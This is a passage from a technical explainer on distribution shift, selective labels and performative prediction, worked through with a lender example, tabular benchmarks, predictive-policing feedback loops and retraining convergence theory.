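In the group version, the lender divides its records into groups and lets 𝓑 contain every mixture of them. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss and equals that group's loss. Training alternates between raising the weights of groups with high losses and adjusting the model to reduce the weighted loss.

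*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) shows that a large network can have a low loss on every group in its training data but a higher loss on new members of those groups. The gap is large unless training includes enough regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit the data.

The choice of set matters as well. Suppose the lender must make a single default prediction for everybody and measures loss by squared error. Its average loss depends on the prediction and on next year's mix:

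| Lower-income share of applicants | Predict 8% | Predict 11% | Predict 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the old mix) | 0.0736 | 0.0745 | 0.0880 |
| 40% (case A) | 0.0988 | 0.0979 | 0.1060 |
| 100% | 0.1744 | 0.1681 | 0.1600 |

If the set contains every mixture, the worst case is a population of only lower-income applicants, and DRO gives 20%, a poor choice for both mixes the lender has seen. If the set contains only lower-income shares between 20% and 40%, DRO gives 11%, which is the best choice in case A and does almost as well as the best choice if the mix stays as it was. Protecting against an implausible population can therefore do more harm than the shift it guards against. As with weighting, a model that predicts each band separately avoids the trade-off in this example.

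The set of group mixtures leaves out case B because the lower-income group itself changes there. Other versions of DRO allow any reweighting of individual records up to some distance from the training data, often measured by the χ² or Kullback–Leibler divergence. These reweightings can change Y given X. However, the worst case can be a population full of borrowers who defaulted through bad luck, because it puts extra weight on whichever records the model predicts badly. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* warns that general sets of this kind can produce "overly pessimistic models".

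### Features that predict equally well everywhere

Another approach to an unknown target is to use only features whose relation to the outcome holds across environments, such as hospitals, regions or years. Butler and colleagues favour such stable predictors in healthcare, where several parts of the distribution often change at once. They describe a model that predicts lung cancer from features such as smoking and recent weight loss. If a health service widens its screening programme, doctors find some cancers before patients have lost much weight, so the relation between weight loss and cancer differs from that in the old records. In their causal graph, the screening change acts directly only on weight loss, so a model built on smoking history would be affected less.

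When the causal graph is unknown, methods such as invariant risk minimisation can be used to search the data for stable features, meaning a representation for which the same predictor works best in every training environment. The lender would need records from at least two environments that differ in the relevant way. Records from ten years of steady employment are little help in identifying which features will predict the same way in a recession. The lender may also have to drop a feature that predicts well today.

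### Evidence from tabular data

Robust methods have had mixed results on tabular data, which includes loan records. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks, each with a real difference between the training and target populations. The methods included three kinds of DRO and several designed to find stable features. None received any information about the target. The loss of accuracy varied greatly between tasks. A well-tuned tree model lost about 1 percentage point when it predicted income in a new region, but 23 points when it predicted repayment of home equity credit for borrowers at a different risk level.

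In Gardner and colleagues' comparison, no method consistently beat ordinary tree ensembles such as XGBoost. The robust methods tended to show a smaller gap in accuracy between the old and new populations, but mainly because they were less accurate on the old one. Across all tasks and methods, accuracy on the old population correlated with accuracy on the new one (0.81), so improving the ordinary model was usually a sensible way to prepare for shift. The comparison was a little uneven because the distributionally robust optimization (DRO) models used plain neural networks rather than trees.

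Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) offer a likely explanation in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They examined 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets and found that the most common form of shift was a change in Y given X, which importance weighting cannot correct. The paper's later revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, reports that robust algorithms did no better than standard ones, and that model type and hyperparameter tuning affected performance more than the DRO set or its size did.

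Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, attribute the frequent changes in Y given X in tabular data to missing variables. For example, two people with the same recorded income may face very different living costs in two states. The team studied 7,650 pairs of training and target states across three tasks and found that a few labelled cases from the target can help. On a task about public health insurance, they turned each record into text, encoded it with a language model and trained a small network on the result. Adjusting that network on 32 labelled cases from the target state improved its performance by 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs. A lender entering a new region might therefore gain more from its first few dozen completed loans there than from a robust method that uses no labelled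 cases from the region.

The newest evidence is more favourable to DRO, at least when the aim is to protect the worst-served group. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (October 2026), Kim, Jo and Chae tested more than 30 methods on several datasets, including US census records on income from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. The methods included tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is the best known. These models are pretrained on many tables and use labelled examples from a new table to make predictions for it.

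The researchers divided people into four groups by sex and the outcome to be predicted, and separately into four groups by race and that outcome. "Mean" below is the unweighted average of accuracy over the four groups, and "worst" is the accuracy in the lowest-scoring group. Both are averaged over the sex and race groupings, and over three states or three moves between states.

| Method | Group labels used in training? | Same state: mean / worst (%) | New state: mean / worst (%) |
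|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ordinary training | No | 77.9 / 63.7 | 77.2 / 62.6 |
| XGBoost | No | 79.1 / 66.1 | 78.2 / 64.3 |
| TabPFN | No | 79.6 / 66.8 | 78.2 / 64.2 |
| Neural network, χ²-DRO | No | 75.9 / 65.0 | 73.4 / 60.9 |
| TabPFN, group DRO with estimated groups | No | 79.2 / 71.1 | 78.5 / 68.3 |
| Neural network, group DRO | Yes | 79.8 / 78.0 | 79.0 / 76.0 |
| TabPFN, group DRO | Yes | 79.9 / 77.2 | 79.2 / 76.9 |
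| TabICL (another foundation model), group-balanced examples | Yes | 79.9 / 76.1 | 79.5 / 76.2 |

Group DRO raised the neural network's worst-group accuracy by more than 13 points in both settings, and its mean accuracy also rose. On a separate dataset of credit card customers, XGBoost predicted default correctly for 31% of its worst group, and group DRO for 62%.

The gain seems to come mostly from treating the groups more evenly, and less from resistance to the move to a new state. When the neural network predicted for a new state, its worst-group accuracy fell by 2.0 points with group DRO and by 1.1 points with ordinary training. A much simpler method, giving TabICL a balanced set of examples from each group, achieved most of the improvement. Because the mean counts every group equally, it doesn't show whether accuracy fell in the whole population, where some groups are much larger than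 others.

The results were less reliable without group labels. Kim and colleagues estimated the groups by clustering similar records, then changed 0.016% of TabPFN's parameters. This improved worst-group accuracy on average, but in the move from Massachusetts to Michigan it lowered that accuracy from 71.9% to 66.4%, whereas using the true groups raised it to 76.4%. The team suspects that the clusters did not match the test groups.

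DRO over individual records did badly. The χ² results in the table come from an earlier study, but Kim and colleagues also tried the method on TabPFN with sets of different sizes. Averaged over the six income settings, worst-group accuracy was 65.3% with ordinary average loss minimisation, 63.3% with the smallest set and about 60% with the larger ones. For a lender that can name the groups it worries about, group DRO or simple balancing is the better-supported choice.

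### A target that does not depend on the model

All these designs assume that the lender's choice of model does not affect the target distribution. In importance weighting, the ratio q(x)/p(x) does not depend on θ. If the lender's own prices drove away higher-income customers, weights computed from this year's applicants are correct only for this year's prices. Under a different model, the ratio would be q_θ(x)/p(x), which the lender cannot measure in advance. Methods that keep a classifier fair under covariate shift usually make the same assumption.

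DRO allows for many targets, but in its standard form the lender fixes the set of targets before choosing a model, so the set doesn't depend on the model. (Some researchers have extended robust methods to sets that do.) Suppose the lender in case B believes that the default rate among lower-income borrowers could be anywhere from 20% to 35%. With squared error, the prediction that minimises the worst-case loss is 35%. The lender then charges these borrowers the higher interest rate, and 35% of them default. If it had predicted 20% and charged the standard rate, 20% would have defaulted and the prediction would have been just as accurate. DRO rules out the 20% prediction because it calculates that prediction's worst-case loss at a 35% default rate, which only the higher interest rate would have produced.

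## Learning when the policy decides which outcomes are recorded

So far the lender has avoided the problem of selective labels by giving every applicant a loan, but most lenders refuse some people. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes it in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases them. Released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, so a model that predicts well for them may predict badly for the rest, and no one can tell from the court's records whether it does.

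As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, a model trained on such records estimates P(Y | X, T = 1), where T is 1 for an approved loan and 0 for a refusal. This is the chance of the outcome given X among approved applicants. The lender needs P(Y | X), the chance among all applicants.

### When weighting is enough

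Let π(x) now be the probability that the old policy approved a person with features x. If approval depended only on recorded features, then, as Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) show in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, the records follow

P(X, Y | T = 1) ∝ π(X) · P(X) · P(Y | X)

The distribution of applicants with recorded outcomes differs from the distribution of all applicants only by the factor π(x), the probability that an applicant with features x has a recorded outcome under the policy. The difference is therefore a covariate shift, which importance weighting removes by giving each record a weight of 1/π(x).

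Suppose the lender approves every higher-income applicant and a random quarter of the lower-income ones. From 100 applicants it gets 80 higher-income borrowers, four of whom default, and five lower-income borrowers, one of whom defaults. The recorded default rate is 5/85, or 5.9%. Counting each lower-income record four times gives 8/100, the true rate for all applicants.

Suppose instead that loan officers choose which quarter of lower-income applicants to approve by asking about savings, which nobody records. Those they approve default at 8%, and those they refuse would have defaulted at 24%, so the average for lower-income applicants is still 20%. Counting each lower-income record four times now gives an overall rate of 5.6%. Weighting by income alone can't correct this underestimate, because borrowers and refused applicants with the same income have different default risks.

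If a strict cut-off excludes all lower-income applicants, π(x) is zero for them and the weight 1/π(x) is undefined. Any prediction about them extrapolates from other people. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this problem is normal under selective labels, because the people experts find easiest to refuse never appear in the outcome data. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

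### Why a strict cut-off does not correct itself

Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender one unit and a default costs it three, so the lender breaks even at a default rate of 25%. Suppose also that lower-income applicants default at a rate of 20%. If the lender believes their rate is 10%, it lends to them, observes the true rate and corrects its belief. If it believes their rate is 30%, it refuses them all and records no outcomes that could correct the belief, so its excessive caution can last indefinitely.

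Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that a lender never reaches the best rule if its first cut-off is stricter than the best one and no update approves anyone the previous rule would have refused. Many learning algorithms change a model only when it makes errors on its training data, so they stop once the model fits the accepted cases perfectly.

They also simulated a new bank with US credit scores. The bank needed 70% of its loans repaid, chose a starting cut-off, and trained a logistic regression on the outcomes of the applicants it approved from a pool of 10,000. Starting cut-offs of 650 or more led to essentially useless decisions, and more data of the same kind did not help. Some lower cut-offs led to nearly optimal decisions. Here the single score and the simple model made it possible to extrapolate below the cut-off, but a lender can't count on that when it has no outcomes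 there to check against.

### Retraining on accepted cases alone

Retraining can make a model much worse even if the population never changes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Each applicant has one feature, x, which is 1 for 10% of people and −1 for the other 90%. Everyone would repay (Y = 1 means repayment here). The model has a single parameter θ between 0 and some maximum B, and it predicts repayment with probability σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The lender approves anyone whose score θx is at least 0.

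If the lender could see every outcome, the average log loss would be

0.9 · log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 · log(1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this function is σ(θ) − 0.1, which is positive for every allowed θ, so the best parameter is 0. At that value, everyone has a score of 0 and gets a loan.

A lender that starts from any θ above 0 approves only the people with x = 1. The loss on their records is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so retraining moves θ to B. If B is 5, the loss on the accepted cases is 0.007 and the model looks almost perfect. Its loss on all applicants is 4.5, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0. The lender refuses 90% of applicants, although all of them would have repaid. Retraining again changes nothing, because the same people get loans.

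The example is deliberately extreme. The model has only one parameter, so it can't raise its prediction for one type of applicant without lowering it for the other. The proof shows that retraining on accepted cases has no general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often real lenders would make errors this large.

### Planning for the worst about refused applicants

The lender does know the features of the people it refuses, and Valdrighi and colleagues use them. Suppose that the chance of repayment for a person with features x lies somewhere between l(x) and u(x). (A lender with no idea can use 0 and 1.) Let ℓ₀ be the model's loss on this person if they default and ℓ₁ its loss if they repay. The expected loss is a weighted average of the two, so it is highest at one end of the range. For each refused applicant, Valdrighi and colleagues use a smooth function that is always above this maximum:

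ℓ₀ + log(e^(l(x)·(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) + e^(u(x)·(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)))

Borrowers, whose outcomes the lender knows, keep their ordinary loss.

In the small example, using the range from 0 to 1 for the refused applicants moves the retrained parameter to about 0.11 instead of B. This is close to the correct value of 0, but any positive θ still gives people with x = −1 a negative score, so the lender would keep refusing them. A nearly correct parameter can still lead to wrong decisions when many people have scores close to the cut-off.

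The method's guarantee concerns the distance between parameters. For logistic regression, one round of training lands within

(R/γ) · E[(1 − T) · (u(X) − l(X))]

of the model that the lender would get if it saw every outcome. Here R is the greatest length of any applicant's feature vector, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves. The expectation counts only refused applicants, so the bound tightens when the lender refuses fewer people or has a narrower range for each.

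Valdrighi and colleagues extend the bound to repeated risk minimisation, in which each round retrains the model on data produced by the last deployed one. Suppose that, with every outcome visible, each round would multiply the distance between any two models by at most η < 1. The lender's models would then converge to one that retraining leaves unchanged. With the worst-case loss, they end up within κ/(1 − η) of that model, where κ is the largest gap from a single round, but they may keep changing within that distance.

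The lender can narrow the ranges by assuming that two people's chances of repaying differ by at most L for each unit of distance between their features. If L is 0.15 and the borrowers nearest to a refused applicant are one unit away and repay 60% of the time, the applicant's chance of repaying is between 45% and 75%.

The team tested the method in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. After each round, credit scores rose for people who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others, by an amount that depended on the model's prediction. Training included a penalty for unequal average scores between Black and white applicants. The method's loss was close to that of a lender that saw every outcome, and its final model was closer to that lender's model than any alternative was. The average range for refused applicants narrowed to 0.08. Adding accepted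 cases from earlier rounds to ordinary retraining hardly helped.

In the main runs, the method used the true value of L, 0.15. Setting L 50% too high or too low left the loss unchanged to three decimal places. But a lender with a strict cut-off can't learn L from its own borrowers, since repayment might drop sharply just below the cut-off. When the team estimated L from 2,000 applicants accepted at random, they got 0.287, and the loss rose by only 0.001. So the method still needs some random acceptance, though less, unless an expert can supply a safe value for L.

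### Using differences between past deciders

Past decisions sometimes resemble an experiment. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, lenient judges release defendants similar to those whom strict judges detain. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this similarity to compare a model with human decision-makers, a method they call contraction.

Suppose the most lenient loan officer approves 90 of every 100 applicants. To test a model at an approval rate of 80%, the lender removes the ten of those 90 borrowers whom the model rates as riskiest and counts the defaults among the remaining 80. It then compares that count with the defaults among borrowers approved by an officer who accepted 80 out of 100 similar applicants. The lender doesn't have to guess any missing outcomes, even if the officers relied on facts they didn't record. However, the method can't test a model at a higher approval rate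 than the most lenient officer's, and it evaluates models but doesn't train them. D'Amour (2025) describes newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that gives such comparisons a stronger statistical basis (*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use random assignment to train a model as well. Suppose a strict officer approves half of the lower-income applicants, and 6% of all the lower-income applicants the officer sees get a loan and default. The group's true default rate is then at least 6%, if nobody the officer refused would have defaulted, and at most 56%, if all of them would have. A lenient officer approves 90%, and 16% get a loan and default, which gives a range from 16% to 26%. Because applicants are assigned at random, both officers see the same sort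 of applicants, so the true rate must lie in both ranges, between 16% and 26%. The lender can then train the model for the worst case within those limits. If every officer refuses the same people, the range stays wide.

An exact estimate requires a further assumption about the unrecorded facts, for instance that every officer responds to them in the same additive way. The default rate would then be the difference in defaults divided by the difference in approvals:

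(16% − 6%) / (90% − 50%) = 25%

If the assumption fails, the true rate might be 20%, with 25% describing only the people whom the lenient officer approves and the strict one refuses. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many applications. They tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, simulating ten officers who responded partly to a hidden factor. Training for the worst case was more accurate than using the exact formula, even in simulations that satisfied the formula's assumption. They suggest this is because the ratio is hard to estimate. Weighting by recorded features did about as well as no correction.

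### Using agreement among experts

Differences between deciders don't help with people whom everyone refuses. For these cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' agreement in place of the missing outcome. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the model gives a case less than, say, a 5% chance of acceptance, they fill in the outcome that the experts expected. They use ordinary weighting for the other cases.

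They tried this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which of more than 15,000 calls a year to investigate. On the real records it made little difference to overall accuracy, partly because there were few calls that staff would almost certainly dismiss. The team then created artificial outcomes in which confident dismissals were always correct. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and adding the extra data fixed this. But that test assumes the experts were right, which is the point in dispute. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) later estimated how far experts would agree when only one of them sees each case. It reports better precision on some high-risk hotline cases that the recorded outcome doesn't fully capture.

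The method puts nobody at extra risk, but it turns any prejudice that the experts share into training data. Experts may also agree because of a rule rather than their expertise. If the law forbids release for some charge, every judge will detain the defendant, whatever the risk. Experts' confidence in their own judgement is also weak evidence that they are right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

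### Accepting some people in order to learn

The most direct remedy is to approve some people whom the model would refuse. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a lender can find the best policy if every kind of applicant has some known chance of approval, however small, and approval depends only on recorded information. The lender can approve everyone it expects to repay and a random few of the rest, then weight each record by 1/π(x), where π(x) is the chance of approval for an applicant with features x. Wei (2020) likewise finds in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* that records from an exploring policy are enough to learn the optimal one.

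Whether random approvals lose money depends on whether the lender's pessimism is justified. The lender breaks even at a default rate of 25% and believes that lower-income applicants default at 30%. If it approves 400 of them at random and its belief is right, 280 repay, 120 default, and it loses 80 units (280 − 3 × 120). If the true rate is 20%, it earns 80 units and discovers a profitable group of customers, because an estimate from 400 loans has a standard error of only two percentage points. But if it approves one in 20, it needs 8,000 lower-income applicants to make 400 such loans, and each of those records counts 20 times. Kilbertus and colleagues warn that small approval probabilities make the estimates much noisier.

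A policy can explore without choosing at random. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) uses 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm to compare three ways of choosing whom to interview. Human recruiters made the real choices. A supervised model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. An exploring algorithm picked those with the highest plausible chance, so between two applicants with the same prediction, it preferred the one whose prediction was less certain.

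| Method of choosing | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the supervised model's, but still far higher than the recruiters'. The firm never used either algorithm, so Li and colleagues worked from past records and inferred the result for applicants without an interview from similar people who had one. This assumes that the recruiters knew nothing important that was missing from the data. Li and colleagues had good reason to assume this, because the recruiters never met the applicants, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. A harder problem is that being hired depends on the firm's own later judgement, so any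 bias among its interviewers would be counted as applicant quality.

### The ethics of randomising

Random decisions treat similar people differently and use some of them to gather information. Kilbertus and colleagues agree that full randomisation would often be unethical, since it would mean releasing defendants by a coin flip. But they argue that a small chance of approval is enough, that the decider can still accept people with certainty where the evidence is good, and that a fixed rule, such as accepting every nth case, could replace chance. A strict cut-off can also harm people. It may keep refusing applicants who would have repaid, and these mistakes go unrecorded because the applicants never get a loan.

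These replies are more convincing for lending than for bail. An extra loan mainly risks the lender's money, though a borrower who defaults also suffers, while an extra release may endanger other people, who have no say in the experiment. Kilbertus and colleagues leave criminal justice to a wider ethical debate. Courts that already assign cases to judges at random can learn a good deal from the differences between judges before anyone proposes randomizing release decisions.

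### Predictive policing: when the loop runs away

A lender's strict cut-off preserves an error, but in policing the error can grow, because more patrols in a district produce more records of crime there, which then lead to more patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains balls of two colours, one for each of two districts. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

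When both districts have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the balls present at the start. The police never learn that the districts are alike. Now suppose that a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in the north and 11% of the time in the south. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, which would send 11/21, or 52%, to the south. If the south currently gets a share s of patrols, its expected share of new records is

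0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s))

The south's share of new records is 52% when its share of patrols, s, is 50%, 62% when s is 60%, and 91% when s is 90%. Its share of new records is always higher than its share of patrols, so patrols tend to keep shifting south until, in the long run, they are all there.

The correction is to discard a share of each district's discoveries equal to its share of patrols. If the south gets 90% of patrols, the police drop 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the north. The remaining records then arrive in the ratio 11 to 10, however patrols are split. This is a form of inverse weighting, and it too fails if one district gets no patrols.

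Crimes that residents report don't depend on where officers go, so including them weakens the feedback loop. With equal weight on reports and discoveries, the formula in the paper gives the south 54% of patrols, close to the correct 52%. All patrols therefore end up in one district only if the system relies on discoveries alone. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland in which estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier one. With discoveries alone, that district received 100% of patrols in the urn model, and the correction brought its share back to about the right level. Filtering the data in the same way also improved simulated runs of PredPol, a commercial prediction system, though its predictions remained noisy. All these results assume that officers and residents detect crime at its true rate, and the correction may fail if people in one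 district report less.

The Oakland data came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, whose *To Predict and Serve?* (2016) had already simulated PredPol in the city. According to Ensign and colleagues, Lum and Isaac compared its predictions with a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public health surveys. When extra patrols in the simulation led to extra discoveries, the predictions moved far from estimated drug use, and police were repeatedly sent to the same neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac could detect this gap because their measure of drug use didn't come from police records, which would not have revealed it. The simulation couldn't show how real officers would behave or how many more crimes they would record.

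A field trial in Los Angeles provides that kind of evidence, but on a different question. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler compared days on which an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days on which human analysts chose them. They found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests. This result is compatible with the simulation. The trial could detect an immediate effect of replacing analysts with the algorithm, but not a bias that both shared or a feedback loop that built up slowly, because the algorithm and the analysts used the same crime records and both kinds of day added to them. The patrols also targeted burglary and vehicle crime, which victims usually report, so the urn model would predict only weak feedback.

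### Unfairness that remains after correction

Missing outcomes can also defeat an attempt to make a model fair. Suppose two groups each contain 100 applicants who would repay, half with high credit scores and half with low ones. The old policy approved everyone in group 1. In group 2 it approved all the high scorers but only a fifth of the low scorers. The records therefore contain 100 people from group 1 who repaid and 60 from group 2, 50 with high scores and 10 with low ones.

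The lender now wants to approve 80% of the people in each group who would repay, which is the part of equalised odds that concerns repayers. In group 1, it approves all the high scorers and 60% of the low scorers. In group 2, approving 48 of the 60 recorded repayers meets the target, so it approves 96% of the high scorers and none of the low scorers. The approval rate among recorded repayers is 80% in both groups, but among all applicants who would repay, it is 80% in group 1 and 48% in group 2.

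Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that under certain conditions the unfairness remaining after a fairness adjustment harms the same group that the old policy harmed. When a lender screens a group harshly, its records include mostly that group's strongest applicants, and the lender then bases the group's approval threshold on them. In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants, the adjustment always set a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group than it would have with complete data. They also report that a fairness adjustment perpetuated the existing injustice in data from New York's stop-and-frisk policing.

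If the lender knows the features of all its applicants, it can repair the correction by weighting its records. Each low scorer in the records of group 2 counts five times, and the lender arrives at the same rule for both groups. This works only if the old policy approved some low scorers in group 2 and based its decisions on recorded facts alone.

Unrecorded facts can even reverse the direction of the error, as can happen with the mixture of discrimination and selective labels that Rambachan and Roth (2020) study. Suppose loan officers demanded more savings from group 2 without recording those savings. The group's borrowers would then default less often than its rejected applicants with the same recorded features would have. A model trained on those borrowers would underestimate the group's risk, so the lender would approve too many of its members and discover the error when they defaulted.

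## Retraining a model whose predictions change the data

Most organisations respond to distribution shift by retraining on recent data. After a shift from outside, this works until the world changes again. If the model caused the shift, each new model may change the data again. We can isolate this problem by assuming that nothing outside the lender changes and that the lender gives everyone a loan, so it doesn't retrain on accepted cases only.

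### Stable models and optimal models

The distribution map D(θ) of Perdomo and colleagues has no memory, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution of features and outcomes both times. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data from D. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Ordinary training changes θ only in the first position, because it treats the data as fixed. This leads to two different targets:

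- A *performatively optimal* model θ_PO has the lowest performative risk of all the models considered. It minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)).
- A *performatively stable* model θ_PS is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)).

In case B, suppose the lender charges lower-income borrowers the higher interest rate whenever it predicts that more than 30% of them will default. Predictions of 20% and 35% then both match the resulting default rate, so both are stable. But the average squared error is 0.16 for the 20% prediction and 0.2275 for the 35% one, because individual outcomes are harder to predict when the chance of default is closer to a half. Only the 20% prediction is optimal, and a lender that starts at 35% will never reach it by retraining. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

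The lender can check whether a model is stable by retraining on current data and seeing whether the model changes. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, it is much harder to check whether the model is optimal, because the lender would have to compare it with every alternative, each on the data it would produce.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the two targets with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX. The true chance is

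P(Y = 1 | X) = 1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. Training on flips made before the forecast has any effect gives θ = μ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the chance of heads when X = 1 to 0.72, while the model predicts 0.70. Retraining on the new flips gives θ = 0.22, the next round gives 0.222, and further rounds converge to μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.2222.

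With squared error as the loss, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = (θ − μ − εθ)² + [1/4 − (μ + εθ)²]

The first term is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. The second is the uncertainty about the coin that would remain even with a perfect forecast. Their sum is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25.

| Model | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True chance when X = 1 | Squared gap | Uncertainty | Performative risk |
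|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.0004 | 0.2016 | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 | 0.2006 | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.0006 | 0.1994 | 0.2000 |

The stable model's forecast is exactly right. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads, yet its loss is lower. Its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The difference is tiny here but grows with ε. At ε = 0.2, the optimal model predicts 0.833 when the true chance is 0.767.

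### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Their condition involves three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes: W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that cases have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
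- The smoothness β limits how much the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to θ) changes when a case moves by one unit.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum curvature. On any fixed data, the gradient at a distance d from the best parameters is at least γd.

If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated risk minimisation converges to a single stable model from any starting point. This follows from comparing what happens after the lender deploys two different models, θ and φ. Retraining on the data from θ gives the model G(θ), and retraining on the data from φ gives G(φ).

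1. The two datasets differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖.
2. For any one model, the average gradients on the two datasets therefore differ by at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
3. G(φ) is the best model for the data from φ, so its gradient there is zero. Its gradient on the data from θ is then at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
4. On the data from θ, the best model is G(θ), so curvature makes the gradient at G(φ) at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.
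5. Combining the last two steps gives ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

Each round of retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If φ is the stable model, retraining does not change it, and the other model moves closer to it. In the coin example β equals γ, so the factor is ε, and the distance to the stable model falls tenfold each round.

If the ratio reaches 1, retraining can fail. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with squared error in which the model predicts a single number θ and the outcome is always 1 + εθ. Each round of retraining therefore replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Starting from 0, the sequence for ε = 0.5 is 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the stable value of 2. For ε = 1 it is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable model exists. For ε = 2 a stable model exists at −1, but the sequence is 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on, moving further from it each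 round.

Strong convexity of the loss is necessary to guarantee that retraining converges, even when the data respond only weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues construct an example with a loss linear in θ where retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. In ordinary training, a lack of strong convexity usually only slows convergence.

Retraining can also fail to settle when decisions change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a hospital gives follow-up care to patients whose predicted risk of readmission is at least 20%, and that care cuts their risk from 30% to 10%. If the model predicts 30%, the patients receive care and 10% return. The retrained model then predicts 10%, so the hospital withdraws care and 30% return. Retraining keeps alternating between these two models because no prediction matches the readmission rate it leads to. The model with the lowest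 squared error on the data its own predictions produce predicts 20%, the lowest prediction that still triggers care. This is ten percentage points too high, but the patients benefit because they continue to receive care.

### What the theorem leaves out

Logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large parameters can satisfy the conditions, but neural networks generally don't, because their loss isn't convex in their parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two ways around this. Mofakhami and colleagues measure sensitivity by how much the model's predictions change, so they need the loss to be convex only in the predictions. Li and Wai don't require convexity, but they prove only that training reaches a point where the gradient on the current data is close to zero.

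Time is a bigger obstacle for a lender. Bringing the model a thousand times closer to the stable one takes ten rounds if εβ/γ is 0.5, and 66 if it is 0.9. A lender that waits a year for defaults in each round would need a decade even in the better case. Borrowers may also take years to learn how a new model works, so the data from each round may not yet reflect the model's full effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues conclude that full retraining in every round is practical only when samples are easy to obtain, for example from a good simulation of the response.

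The lender can choose how often to deploy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare two versions of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each case. One version deploys each adjustment immediately, while the other makes many adjustments between deployments, which takes fewer deployments but more cases in total. Deploying immediately works well when the data respond weakly to the model, and waiting converges faster when they respond more strongly.

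### How far a stable model can be from the best one

A stable model may be good enough if it is close to the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ

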